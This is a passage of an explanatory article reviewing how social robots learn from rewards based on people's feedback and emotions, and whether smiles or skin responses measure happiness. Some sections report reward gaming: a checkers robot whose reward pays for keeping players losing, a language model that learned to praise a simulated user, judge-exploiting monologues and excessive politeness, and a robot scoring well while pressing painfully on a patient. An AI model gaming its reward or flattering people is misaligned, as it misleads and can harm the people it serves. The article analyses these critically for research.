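| Normal, concise | 63.3% of 98 | 39.2% of 148 | 55.6% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% of 240 | 36.2% of 105 | 50.0% of 18 |
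| Fast, concise | 37.5% of 16 | 38.6% of 114 | 44.4% of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 59.8% of 117 |

The robot used normal detailed speech in half of its encounters when it was rewarded for ratings, but in 4% when it was rewarded for two turns. With the two-turn reward, it used slow concise speech in 42% of encounters. Fast detailed speech had the highest success rate under that reward, even though it never led to a goodbye.

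Song and colleagues suggest that a normal pace is comfortable, that concise answers let people finish their business and leave, and that fast, detailed talk gives people more to respond to. They also suggest that slow, concise speech makes the robot seem careful and approachable. Confusion could also explain the two-turn results. A visitor who can't follow a long answer at 1.6 times normal speed and says "What?" has completed a second turn, and the reward counts it the same as a second turn from a fascinated visitor.

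The differences between the leading styles are small. Under the goodbye reward, four styles fall between 33% and 39%, so their order could be due to chance. Under the two-turn reward, the top two are nearly tied and normal concise speech is four points behind. When styles are this close, Thompson sampling can settle on different ones in two runs with the same reward. Song and colleagues ran each reward once, on different days and floors, so some of the difference in results between rewards may be due to chance or a change in the visitors.

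The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. If every style led to a goodbye 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of the six would fail all five of its opening trials would be about two in three, and the algorithm would then rarely use that style. Thompson sampling is designed to avoid styles that look bad, which is sensible for a working robot but leaves researchers with little evidence about those styles.

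### Choosing at random did as well

Song and colleagues also ran Sota with styles chosen at random, and recorded all three outcomes for the same 450 encounters. That run was mainly on holidays, while the others were mostly on weekdays, so they consider a comparison unfair and report it only in an appendix.

| Style, chosen at random | High rating | Goodbye | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41.9% | 27.0% | 40.5% |
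| Slow, detailed | 40.3% | 29.2% | 51.4% |
| Normal, concise | 62.8% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Normal, detailed | 56.6% | 43.4% | 64.5% |
| Fast, concise | 73.7% | 50.0% | 67.1% |
| Fast, detailed | 71.6% | 47.3% | 75.7% |

Overall, random choice succeeded about as often as the learning robot: 58% against 57% for ratings, 37% against 36% for goodbyes and 58% against 57% for two turns. Holiday visitors may be easier to please, in which case learning could have helped on weekdays. The study doesn't show that learning helped, because it had no random run on the same kind of day.

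The holiday run also complicates the claim that each reward leads to its own style, because the two fast styles did best on all three measures. Fast detailed speech produced a goodbye in 35 of 74 holiday encounters, after producing none in eight weekday encounters. A style with the holiday success rate would fail eight times in a row less than 1% of the time, so the visitors or the conditions had probably changed.

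The two runs can be used to estimate how much satisfaction a designer would lose by rewarding something else. On holidays, the best style for producing a second turn had 71.6% high ratings and the best style for ratings had 73.7%, so rewarding second turns would have lowered the share of high ratings by about two points. On the other days, two styles were equally good at producing a second turn, but the loss would have been 7 points if the robot had settled on fast detailed speech and 22 if it had settled on slow concise speech. The goodbye reward would not have lowered ratings in either run, since its best style also had the highest ratings, but a designer could not have known that in advance without collecting ratings too.

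### Crowds and lone visitors

Song and colleagues coded the videos for crowds, companions, requests for directions and the visitor's apparent reason for talking to the robot, then used statistical models to test whether the best speaking style depended on these factors. Under the two-turn reward, detailed speech at normal speed and concise speech at fast speed did comparatively badly when bystanders were near. Concise speech at normal speed did comparatively well with visitors who were alone under the goodbye reward.

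The paper reports that lone visitors were harder to please than groups, with about a fifth of the odds of giving a high rating. In a model of this kind, that figure applies only to slow concise speech, the baseline style. For normal detailed speech, lone visitors' odds in the same model were about one and a half times those of groups.

Visitors with an educational motive seemed to rate three of the styles much more highly than slow concise speech, but the estimates are extremely imprecise. For normal detailed speech, the relative increase in the odds could be from about 1.2-fold to 160-fold. The coders also agreed only moderately about visitors' motives. Across the three models, ten of 114 estimated effects were statistically significant by the usual test, and five or six would be expected to be significant by chance.

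Sota's bandit, like Nao's in the snakes and ladders trial, had no state, so it couldn't use such patterns even where they are real. Song and colleagues recommend that future robots consider the situation, such as visitors' emotional expressions, when choosing.

### The price of a refused handshake

In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) changed the penalty for failure but kept the same definition of success, whereas the mall study changed that definition. Their Pepper robot could wait, look towards someone, wave, or offer a handshake. A touch sensor under a woollen glove detected whether the person took its hand. The robot earned 1 for a completed handshake, lost 0.1 for an offer that nobody accepted, and got nothing for the other three actions. It collected experience for about four hours a day over 14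 days and trained its network while resting.

The researchers then trained networks with five different penalties. With no penalty, the robot always tried to shake hands. With a penalty of 1, it was reluctant to offer at all. A little arithmetic explains the shift. If a person takes the robot's hand with probability $p$ and a refusal costs $c$, then, ignoring later rewards, an offer is worth making when

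$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a refusal | Chance of success above which an offer pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

To decide which robot behaved best, Qureshi and colleagues asked three volunteers to look at short sequences of recorded frames and judge whether the action the network had chosen in each was right. The network with the penalty of 0.1 did best, with the volunteers approving of 95.3% of its decisions. This is a better test than counting handshakes, since the robot with no penalty could have collected many by repeatedly offering its hand to everyone. But the people who had met the robot did not rate it, and volunteers looking at pictures may be more forgiving of an unwanted handshake than the person being offered it.

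The same trade-off would arise with jokes. If Pepper earned a point for each laugh and lost nothing for a failed joke, it would have a reason to keep telling jokes to a partner who almost never laughed. If it also lost a point for each failed joke, it would tell one only when it thought the chance of a laugh was at least half. A designer can't tell from the reward formula alone which version would be better company, so someone has to judge the resulting behaviour, as the volunteers did.

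### Asking people or watching them

Neither of these studies used affect as a reward. McQuillin, Churamani and Gunes (2022), in *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*, come closer to the comparison that matters for Cuayáhuitl's proposal. They first trained a robot waiter on crowd workers' judgements of how it should approach a customer. It then adapted either to the customer's facial expressions, which the researchers call implicit feedback, or to what the customer said in reply, which they call explicit. (Akalin and Loutfi count spoken feedback as implicit, so the labels vary between papers.)

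Each of the 21 participants met four versions of the robot waiter: one that adapted to facial expressions, one that adapted to participants' replies, the pre-trained version without further learning, and one that behaved at random. McQuillin and colleagues recorded faces and replies in all four conditions. Participants found both adaptive waiters more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and their positioning more appropriate. Adapting to facial expressions alone was therefore enough to improve the experience, which is encouraging for an affect reward.

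Participants nevertheless preferred the waiter that learned from their words. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023), which summarises the experiment, concludes that adapting to affect alone is insufficient for interactions built around a task. That seems plausible, because a customer who frowns may want the waiter to come closer, go away or bring something else, whereas "a bit further back, please" makes the request clear. Part of the preference was almost guaranteed by the study's design, though, because this waiter's clearest advantage was on questions about understanding and adapting to what participants said, and it was the only version that learned from their words.

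The experiment did not combine the two signals. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that found benefits from combining them, mostly in controlled settings. For a game robot, the obvious combination is expressions during play, when asking for a rating would be a nuisance, and a rating at the end.

### When the robot asks

Song and colleagues counted an encounter as a success only if the visitor rated it at least 6 out of 7. Visitors in their previous studies had rated generously, so counting a 5 as a success would have made most encounters successes. The higher cut-off splits encounters more evenly but discards information. If one style gets a 7 from half of visitors and a 1 from the rest, while another gets a 5 from everyone, the second has the higher average, 5 against 4, but only the first ever counts as a success. A robot rewarded this way would learn the first style, even though it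 annoys half of visitors.

People's generosity may also depend on who starts the feedback exchange. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of robots that learned from people and finds no generally preferred way of collecting feedback. In its virtual reality experiment, 44 people sorted crates while a robot carried them back and forth, and gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance. For one group, the question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt, while the other group opened it whenever they liked.

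| | Question popped up | People volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share positive | 93% | 78% |

The prompts produced more answers without measurably more mental effort, but the answers were less informative about how people felt. Coroiu and colleagues compared the answers with a questionnaire on perceived safety, given after the session. Among people who volunteered feedback, each step up on the researchers' safety scale nearly tripled the odds of a thumbs up. Among those who were prompted, each step raised the odds by about 7%, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. Someone who feels uneasy as the robot brushes past can report it at once if the button is always available, but may have dismissed the feeling by the time a prompt appears.

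The robot did not learn from any of these answers, so the experiment compares the quality of the feedback, not the behaviour it would produce. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback. A robot that depends on voluntary feedback would have to learn without any from such people, and it couldn't safely count their silence as approval.

Another problem, which Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the prompts arrived just as a part of the task had been completed, when people may have been inclined to answer kindly. A game robot that asked for a rating straight after the last move would have a similar problem, because the answer would depend partly on who had just won.

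## Retraining from recorded games and simulated partners

The mall study needed more than 1,400 encounters to test six speaking styles under three rewards. A robot that also chose its jokes, gestures and moves would need far more, and people would have to put up with its bad choices. *Batch Recurrent Q-Learning for Backchannel Generation Towards Engaging Agents* (Hussain, Erzin and colleagues, 2019) describes training on live people as slow and very tiring for them, especially while the policy is still poor.

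Pepper avoided this problem by practising noughts and crosses against a simulated opponent, but that opponent had no feelings to measure. To retrain a robot on its partner's happiness, a designer can instead record people playing or build a simulated partner that reacts emotionally.

### What a recording can replace

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded interactions, without new trials. Each entry in the recording holds a state, the robot's action, the reward and the next state. The program can reuse the same entries many times, so a single awkward moment can contribute to thousands of updates. If the researchers keep the raw signals, they can change the reward formula, recompute the reward for every entry and train again without recruiting more participants.

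A recording can't show how a partner would have reacted to something the robot never did. This causes trouble for programs like Pepper's, which update the estimated value of each action using their highest estimate for the next action. If the robot never tried an action in some state, its estimate there is a guess, and the highest of several guesses is usually too high. A robot learning from live interaction would try the action, get less reward than estimated and correct the estimate. A program learning only from recordings keeps the error and spreads it to its estimates for earlier states.

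### A checkers robot that reads faces and skin

In *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025) used this approach with a Baxter robot that plays American checkers. They had students with learning difficulties in mind. One camera films the player's face, another films the board, and a wearable sensor measures the player's skin response.

Each of the 18 states combines the player's position in the game (winning, losing or level), facial expression (happy, angry or neutral) and arousal (present or absent). Each of the nine actions combines a happy, angry or neutral face on the robot's screen with an instruction to make the game harder, make it easier or leave the difficulty unchanged. Because the robot can adjust the difficulty, its reward can influence who wins, which was not possible in the classroom and laboratory trials.

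The reward is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\text{GameScore} + 2 \times \text{EmoScore})$$

$$\text{EmoScore} = \text{FEScore} \times (1 - e^{-n})$$

GameScore is 1 when the player is losing and −1 when the player is winning. FEScore is 1 for a happy face and −1 for an angry one. The number $n$ counts peaks in the skin's conductance, which Chu and colleagues treat as a measure of how intense the feeling is. The factor $1-e^{-n}$ is 0 with no peaks, 0.63 with one and 0.86 with two. Counting a neutral face as 0, the reward comes to:

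| Player | No peaks | One peak | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing, happy | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Losing, neutral | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Losing, angry | 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| Winning, happy | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Winning, neutral | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Winning, angry | −0.33 | −0.75 | −0.91 |

When there are no peaks, the player's face doesn't affect the reward. The robot's reward falls by 0.33 when a player smiles calmly while winning, and rises by 0.33 when a player scowls calmly while losing. The formula therefore doesn't count quiet pleasure, which many people would look for in a board game.

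For any given face and skin response, the robot's reward is 0.67 higher when the player is losing. Although affect has twice the weight of the game, a happy winner always earns the robot less than the 0.33 it gets for a straight-faced loser, however many peaks the skin sensor detects. The robot therefore gets more reward for keeping a bored player behind than for letting that player win and be delighted. A happy winner earns it more than a loser does only if the loser is angry and the sensor detects at least one peak.

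The game term is highest when the player is behind, so it doesn't encourage the robot to maintain an appropriate level of challenge, as Chu and colleagues say it does. A challenging game is a close one. The robot also earns the reward at every step, so once it leads against an unexcited player, it can earn more by prolonging the game. A term that peaked when both sides had equal numbers of pieces would match the stated aim better. If the log includes the piece counts, the researchers could test that version on the same recording.

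### Learning from 232 decisions

Five people played while the robot picked its actions at random. Each session lasted about 36 minutes and produced about 46 decisions, or one every 47 seconds. At that pace, 10,000 decisions would take 130 hours of play, so reusing data is appealing.

The recording contains 232 decisions. Eighteen states and nine actions make 162 possible pairs, and the robot tried 63% of them, or about 102. Each tried pair has just over two examples on average. The remaining 60 have none, so the program has to estimate their values without data. Two examples are also very few for learning how people react to an angry robot face, especially if both come from the same person.

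Chu and colleagues compared six learning algorithms on this recording, each with 48 combinations of settings such as network size. One, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers its estimates for actions that the data don't support. Another, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), chooses only among actions similar to the recorded ones. The other four were the ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) that Pepper's method builds on; double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimation; soft actor-critic (SAC); and neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ), an older method.

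For each trained policy, the researchers compared the program's estimate of the total reward from the start of a game with −1.36, the average discounted total in the recorded games. They call this average the ground truth.

| Algorithm | Average estimate | Lowest estimate | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −0.39 | −1.13 | 0.23 |
| BCQ | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.44 |
| Double DQN | 0.39 | 0.14 | 1.50 |
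| DQN | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.81 |
| SAC | 2.24 | 1.45 | 2.80 |
| NFQ | 29.75 | 3.70 | 5.06 |

One of NFQ's estimates reached 323.68, but the discounted total cannot exceed 100, even in an endless game, because no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The comparison is useful for catching such failures.

### An error measured against random play

The figure of −1.36 is what a robot earned by choosing at random. A policy that has learned something should earn more, so a correct estimate of its value should be above −1.36, and this test would count the difference as an error. For example, a policy that kept the robot ahead of a straight-faced player for 46 decisions would earn about 12 points, and a perfect prediction of that value would have an error of more than 13. A policy that had learned nothing, with an estimate of −1.36, would have an error of zero.

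The table shows this bias. Every algorithm's average estimates were above −1.36, so the setting with the smallest error was always the one with the lowest estimate. CQL, which is designed to produce low estimates, came first. It may well be the best choice for a recording this small, but a test that favours low estimates can't establish that.

Chu and colleagues took the measure from *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020), which used it differently. Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies for each of their simulated tasks, ran each policy 100 times, and compared the estimates with the rewards the policies earned. Nearly all the estimates that came out of training were too high. In the worst cases, which involved a simulated humanoid body, the policies with the highest estimates earned the least.

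Paine and colleagues got much better results by estimating each policy's value a second time with a method called fitted Q evaluation. It holds the policy fixed and uses the recorded data to estimate the reward that policy would earn, assuming that it takes its own next action rather than the one with the highest estimated value. For algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour, the resulting ranking of policies usually matched the true ranking closely, with rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks. This is enough for choosing a policy even when the value estimates are wrong. But *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) still treats whether such choices are feasible as an open question, and notes that most papers sidestep it by reporting their best settings.

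Another method, importance sampling, reweights the recorded decisions according to how likely the new policy would have been to make them:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

$\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ is the one that produced the recording. The checkers robot chose each action with probability 1/9, so if the new policy is deterministic, a recorded decision that matches it gets a weight of nine and any other gets zero. About 26 of the 232 decisions would match by chance. Only about three would start a run of two matches, and there would probably be no run of three. The recording could therefore give a rough estimate of a policy's immediate reward, but hardly any information about how it would do over a whole game.

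None of these methods measures whether players liked the robot, since they all estimate the formula's reward, which favors players who are losing. Chu and colleagues didn't test any of the learned policies on people or describe which faces or difficulty levels the policies chose. They acknowledge that the recorded dataset is small and that facial expressions only approximate what a person feels.

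### Learning when to laugh

A larger recording can come from people talking to each other, without a robot. Hussain and colleagues used 151 conversations performed by pairs of professional actors to teach an agent when to laugh while listening. They treated one actor as the robot and the other as its partner, then swapped the roles. Sampling 40 times a second gave them about 3 million entries. The state described the partner's speech over the past second, and the action was to laugh or not. The reward was the rate, over 15 seconds, of eye contact, prompt turn-taking and responses such as nods, smiles and laughs.

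Hussain and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate that their best agent would receive a reward of 30.7, compared with 21.47 for the recorded actors and 24.8 for a simpler network without memory. Without thresholds, however, the agents laughed more often than they stayed silent, while the actors laughed about 1.5% of the time. The researchers had warned that constant laughter from the other person makes a conversation very uncomfortable, and they had to impose thresholds to control it.

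People laugh when a conversation is already lively, so laughter in the recording comes with eye contact and quick replies whether or not it causes them. The agent probably learned this correlation as cause and effect. One second of sound is also too little for the agent to tell a joke from a polite pause. The reward's definition of engagement includes listeners' laughs, so it may have counted the agent's own laughs too. No person heard the agent in this experiment, so the figure of 30.7 is a prediction. A companion paper, *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation using Deep Q-Network for Enhancing Engagement* (2019), also uses recorded human conversations for training.

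### An offline agent that met people

In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used recordings of nine people to choose an offline agent's inputs and reward, then tested the agent with people. The agent was a software teammate in a NASA simulation where a person tracks a target, watches gauges, manages fuel and answers radio calls all at once. It could take over one of these tasks at any moment.

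They chose the reward formula that most clearly separated the estimated returns of a good policy from those of a random one. This test shows whether a reward gives a strong learning signal, but not whether it rewards the right thing. A reward for flattery, for example, would separate a flattering robot from a random one very well. All three candidates scored how the tasks were going and whether the person was idle, so none was an affect reward.

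Nineteen people then worked with a rule-based agent in one long session and a learning agent in another. The learning agent was fixed for about half of them and kept learning during the session for the rest.

| | Rules | Trained offline | Still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, asked during the session (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Effort, asked during the session (1 to 5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
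| Workload, asked afterwards (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| "I can rely on the AI", asked afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.0 |

People found that the offline agent took the least effort to work with and that the agent still learning took the most. This modestly supports the worry about training on live partners, although the groups were small. When asked during the session, people trusted the offline agent most, but afterwards they reported relying more on the agent that was still learning. A designer who used trust as a reward would therefore get different results depending on when the robot asked.

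### Simulated partners with feelings

A simulated partner could in principle play the thousands of games that no volunteer would. But training with an affect reward requires a rule for how the simulated partner feels about each remark, and if the designer writes that rule, the robot will learn the designer's guess about how people feel.

Recent work uses language models to simulate the partners. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to comfort simulated users, each with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the reply made the user feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

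Training raised the model's average score on an emotional support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2 and cut the share of conversations that ended in failure from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics scores hardly changed. The same language model played the user in both training and testing, so the results show only that the trained model learned to please that simulator. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the simulator's scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire, but that correlation may not hold after training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

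As training progressed, the model praised users and expressed empathy much more often, and it rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move to genuine empathy. They also ruled out longer replies as the sole cause of the higher scores. However, a simulator that rewarded praise too heavily would produce the same pattern, and telling the two explanations apart would require conversations with people.

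Simulated users are probably too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used an AI agent for practical tasks. The simulated users cooperated too readily, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), however, simulated users made agents look too successful on moderately difficult tasks but not successful enough on the hardest ones.

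Wang and colleagues found that making the simulator harsher didn't help. Their more reserved version accepted 33% of the model's approaches, compared with 52% for the original. Models trained on it did worse than those trained on the original, even when tested on the harsher simulator (44.7 against 59.6 for the better type of model). Their explanation is that a beginner who almost never succeeds gets too little feedback to learn from.

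The instructions in *EIBench* (2026) allow a single reply to change the simulated user's anger and trust by one or two points if it is a generic gesture, and by six to eight only if it really changes the user's stance. This should make empty niceness less rewarding, though a model could still collect small gains by repeating it.

Some developers add a second reward to keep the model's replies natural. *Echo-N1* (2025), for example, adds a score for sounding human to its score for empathy. But when a language model does the scoring, the model being trained can learn to exploit it. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge produced long monologues, repeated earlier lines and became excessively polite. These behaviors were less effective with a stronger judge that was not used in training.

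All these users exist only as text. A simulated checkers player would also need to react to the robot's timing and face, and to losing a piece. Researchers could fit such reactions to recorded games, but the recording by Chu and colleagues has only about two examples of each situation it covers.

### Revising the reward

A reward formula rarely works as intended the first time, so designers train a policy with it, look at what the policy does, revise the formula and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes and revises the formulas. In one round of a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

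The study tested 30 refinements of this cycle, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the formulas were weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjusted the weights. Adjusting weights would only partly fix the checkers reward. A larger weight on emotion would increase the reward for a happy winner, but calm pleasure would still add nothing to the reward.

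People still need to look at the behaviour when more of the process is automated. Two of the researchers watched simulated robots and rated whether they had done the task and whether they had done it naturally. Nine policies for humanoid robots scored at least 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about success (0.83). Judging whether a robot is pleasant company is probably more like judging naturalness, so a handful of raters would not be enough.

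One of the methods in the comparison, CARD, checks a new formula before any training by testing whether it ranks successful recordings above failed ones. The same check would suit a game robot. Researchers could ask players after each game how much they enjoyed it, then test whether the formula gives the enjoyable games a higher total. This check would probably have exposed the checkers reward's problem with calm winners after a few dozen games.

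Researchers can then use recorded games to narrow down the candidate policies, as Paine and colleagues recommend, and test only the most promising ones with people. Chu and colleagues tried 288 combinations of algorithm and settings. Testing five of the resulting policies with ten players each, at 36 minutes a session, would take 30 hours.

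## Whether a smile or a skin response measures happiness

Every affect reward depends on inferring a partner's feelings from outward signs such as a smile or sweaty palms. If that inference is wrong, a better learning algorithm or better-chosen weights won't make the robot better company. Psychologists have studied the link between facial expressions and feelings for decades and still disagree about how strong it is.

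### How often faces match feelings

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on how people express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They call an expression reliable if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific if they rarely make it otherwise. If smiles are unreliable, a robot rewarded for them will often get no reward when its partner is happy. If they aren't specific, it will also be rewarded for smiles from unhappy partners.

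To assess reliability, Barrett and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier work) of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the intensity of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.31. Barrett and colleagues class both figures as weak. They couldn't give an overall figure for specificity because most studies don't report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. A designer who wants to reward smiles needs the specificity figure at least as much as the reliability figures.

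Durán and Fernández-Dols later published a new version of their meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). The average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted face was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. They conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because the association is larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology.

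A correlation of 0.30 between happiness and the strength of a smile is respectable by the standards of psychology, but it makes a smile only weak evidence of how one person feels at one moment. If both follow bell curves and two moments are picked at random, the one with the stronger smile will be the happier one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Happiness may be easier to read from a face than most emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that, of 13 emotions, actors portrayed only happiness, fear and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. But actors are trying to be understood, and even so, viewers judged their faces differently when they knew the scene being acted.

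### Averaging over many faces

The link between facial expressions and feelings becomes much stronger when researchers average over many people. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos of events such as births, funerals and practical jokes. The viewers, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, also reported what they felt. The researchers used the faces to predict the average feelings each video evoked in the viewers' country.

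| Faces used for the prediction | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| One viewer's | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| The average over viewers | 0.70 | 0.80 |

(The figures are correlations, adjusted for sampling error.) One viewer's face is a poor guide because people react so differently to the same video. A single American recording captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American expression, and a single Japanese one captured 3.1%. If one recording captures a share $R_1$, the average of $N$ recordings captures

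$$R_N = \frac{N}{N + (1-R_1)/R_1}$$

By this formula, capturing 80% takes about 24 American viewers or 125 Japanese ones.

This is encouraging for a robot that only needs to learn which jokes people like on average, but less so for one like Tega, the Spanish-learning teammate, which tried to learn each child's preferences from a few sessions. Averaging one partner's smiles does not remove whatever is peculiar to that partner.

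The conditions also favoured a strong link. The researchers told viewers to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, an instruction they added after some people in pilot sessions said they had held back. A laughing baby and a decaying carcass also differ far more than two remarks about a move in noughts and crosses. Some of the researchers, including Cowen, work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software.

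Defenders of a stronger link between expression and emotion don't claim that a smile is enough to measure happiness. In *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they count voice, gaze, posture and touch as signals too. *Mapping the Passions*, a commentary published with the review by Barrett and colleagues, proposes replacing the six basic emotions with a much richer map. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, the commentary recommends measuring the voice, head and body as well as the face, to capture expressions such as embarrassed smiles.

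### Smiling at a broken form

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, compared acted and real frustration. They first asked 15 people to describe a frustrating experience and show their frustration, and about 90% did not smile.

The researchers then gave 27 graduate students a web form that was designed to go wrong. It rejected the date, required at least 500 characters of biography and blocked copying and pasting. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, under a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The form ended with nearly impossible picture puzzles, after which the students had to tell the camera why they had been so slow. The researchers dropped three students who saw through the trick. Of the rest, about 90% smiled while frustrated, although they were alone in the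 room and reported strong frustration afterwards.

Five computer programs sorted clips of people speaking to the camera into frustration, delight and neutral, using the face and the voice (pitch, loudness, pauses and rhythm). The best got 88% right on acted clips and 48% on natural ones, where always guessing "neutral" would have got 38%. Software can therefore score much higher on acted expressions than it will at a games table.

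Hoque and colleagues next extracted 34 clips of smiles, 20 made while filling in the form and 14 made while watching a funny video of a baby. Ten people who watched the clips without sound recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. The best program classified 92% of the clips correctly using how each smile grew and faded over several seconds.

The 92% result is promising but fragile. At most 27 people produced the 34 clips, so the program must have trained on some of the people it was tested on. Delighted smiles also lasted nearly twice as long on average (13.8 seconds against 7.5), and the program padded shorter clips with zeros, so it could have relied partly on length. The difference in length might be real, or it might only reflect the difference between watching a video and typing.

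### Smiles for other people

People also smile to be polite, to smooth over embarrassment or to share a moment. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of winning judo fighters that looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is reputed to be the sign of real happiness. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners made one, all during a social interaction. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

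*More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examines the studies cited in favour of the Duchenne smile and finds that none fully supports treating it as a sign of felt pleasure alone. Fridlund, as summarised by Hoque and colleagues, found that people watching a pleasant video smiled as much when they believed friends were watching it in another room as when the friends were beside them. A humanoid robot that turns its head towards its partner may well affect smiling in the same way as an audience.

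Better smile detectors may not solve this. *HadaSmileNet* (2025) describes software that separates genuine smiles from posed ones, partly by measuring how the eyes, lips and cheeks move as a smile forms, holds and fades. But the students at the broken form weren't posing, and such software may classify a spontaneous smile of exasperation as genuine even when the person is miserable.

### What sweat measures

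Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active. In *Facial thermal variations*, people's skin responses were larger and more frequent for emotional pictures than for neutral ones, but did not differ between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds* lists many studies with the same pattern. The signal reflects arousal, the intensity of a feeling, so a player whose skin conductance jumps after a robot's joke may be delighted or insulted.

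Skin response also depends on more than arousal. *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity* lists attention, habituation and mental effort among its other causes, and *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* adds stress, body temperature and the surroundings. Someone working out a difficult move in a warm room could show a strong response without caring what the robot had just said.

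A robot can use the skin to judge how intense a feeling is and the face to judge whether it is pleasant, but only if it reads the face correctly. The checkers robot's skin-response term, for example, amplifies the score for an exasperated smile just as it does for a happy one. The two signals also overlap, because arousal makes facial reactions stronger, according to *Read My Face*. A broader smile may therefore come from a more intense moment that was no more pleasant.

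### Whose faces the software reads

Kingsford's Social Reward Function assumes that social perception varies little between cultures. Evidence from small-scale societies counts against a strong version of this assumption. Barrett and colleagues report that the wide-eyed, gasping face Western researchers label as fear signals threat or anger to Trobriand Islanders. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania and suggests that people learn from their culture what faces mean.

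Between the United States and Japan, the main difference was one of intensity. Cowen and colleagues found that models trained on faces from one country did worse on the other, but improved dramatically when the researchers rescaled expressions by each country's own average and spread. Many expressions, including those of joy, were simply weaker in Japan. (Only 61 people supplied the Japanese data, and the people and software that labelled the faces relied on the judgements of raters in the United States and India.)

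Some partners' faces move more than others', which matters when a robot pools data from several partners. Suppose a joke raises a reserved partner's smile from 10 to 20 on the software's scale and lowers an expressive partner's from 80 to 40. The expressive partner's preference counts four times as much because that partner's face moves more. Their average smile falls by 15 points, so the robot learns to avoid a joke that one of its two partners liked.

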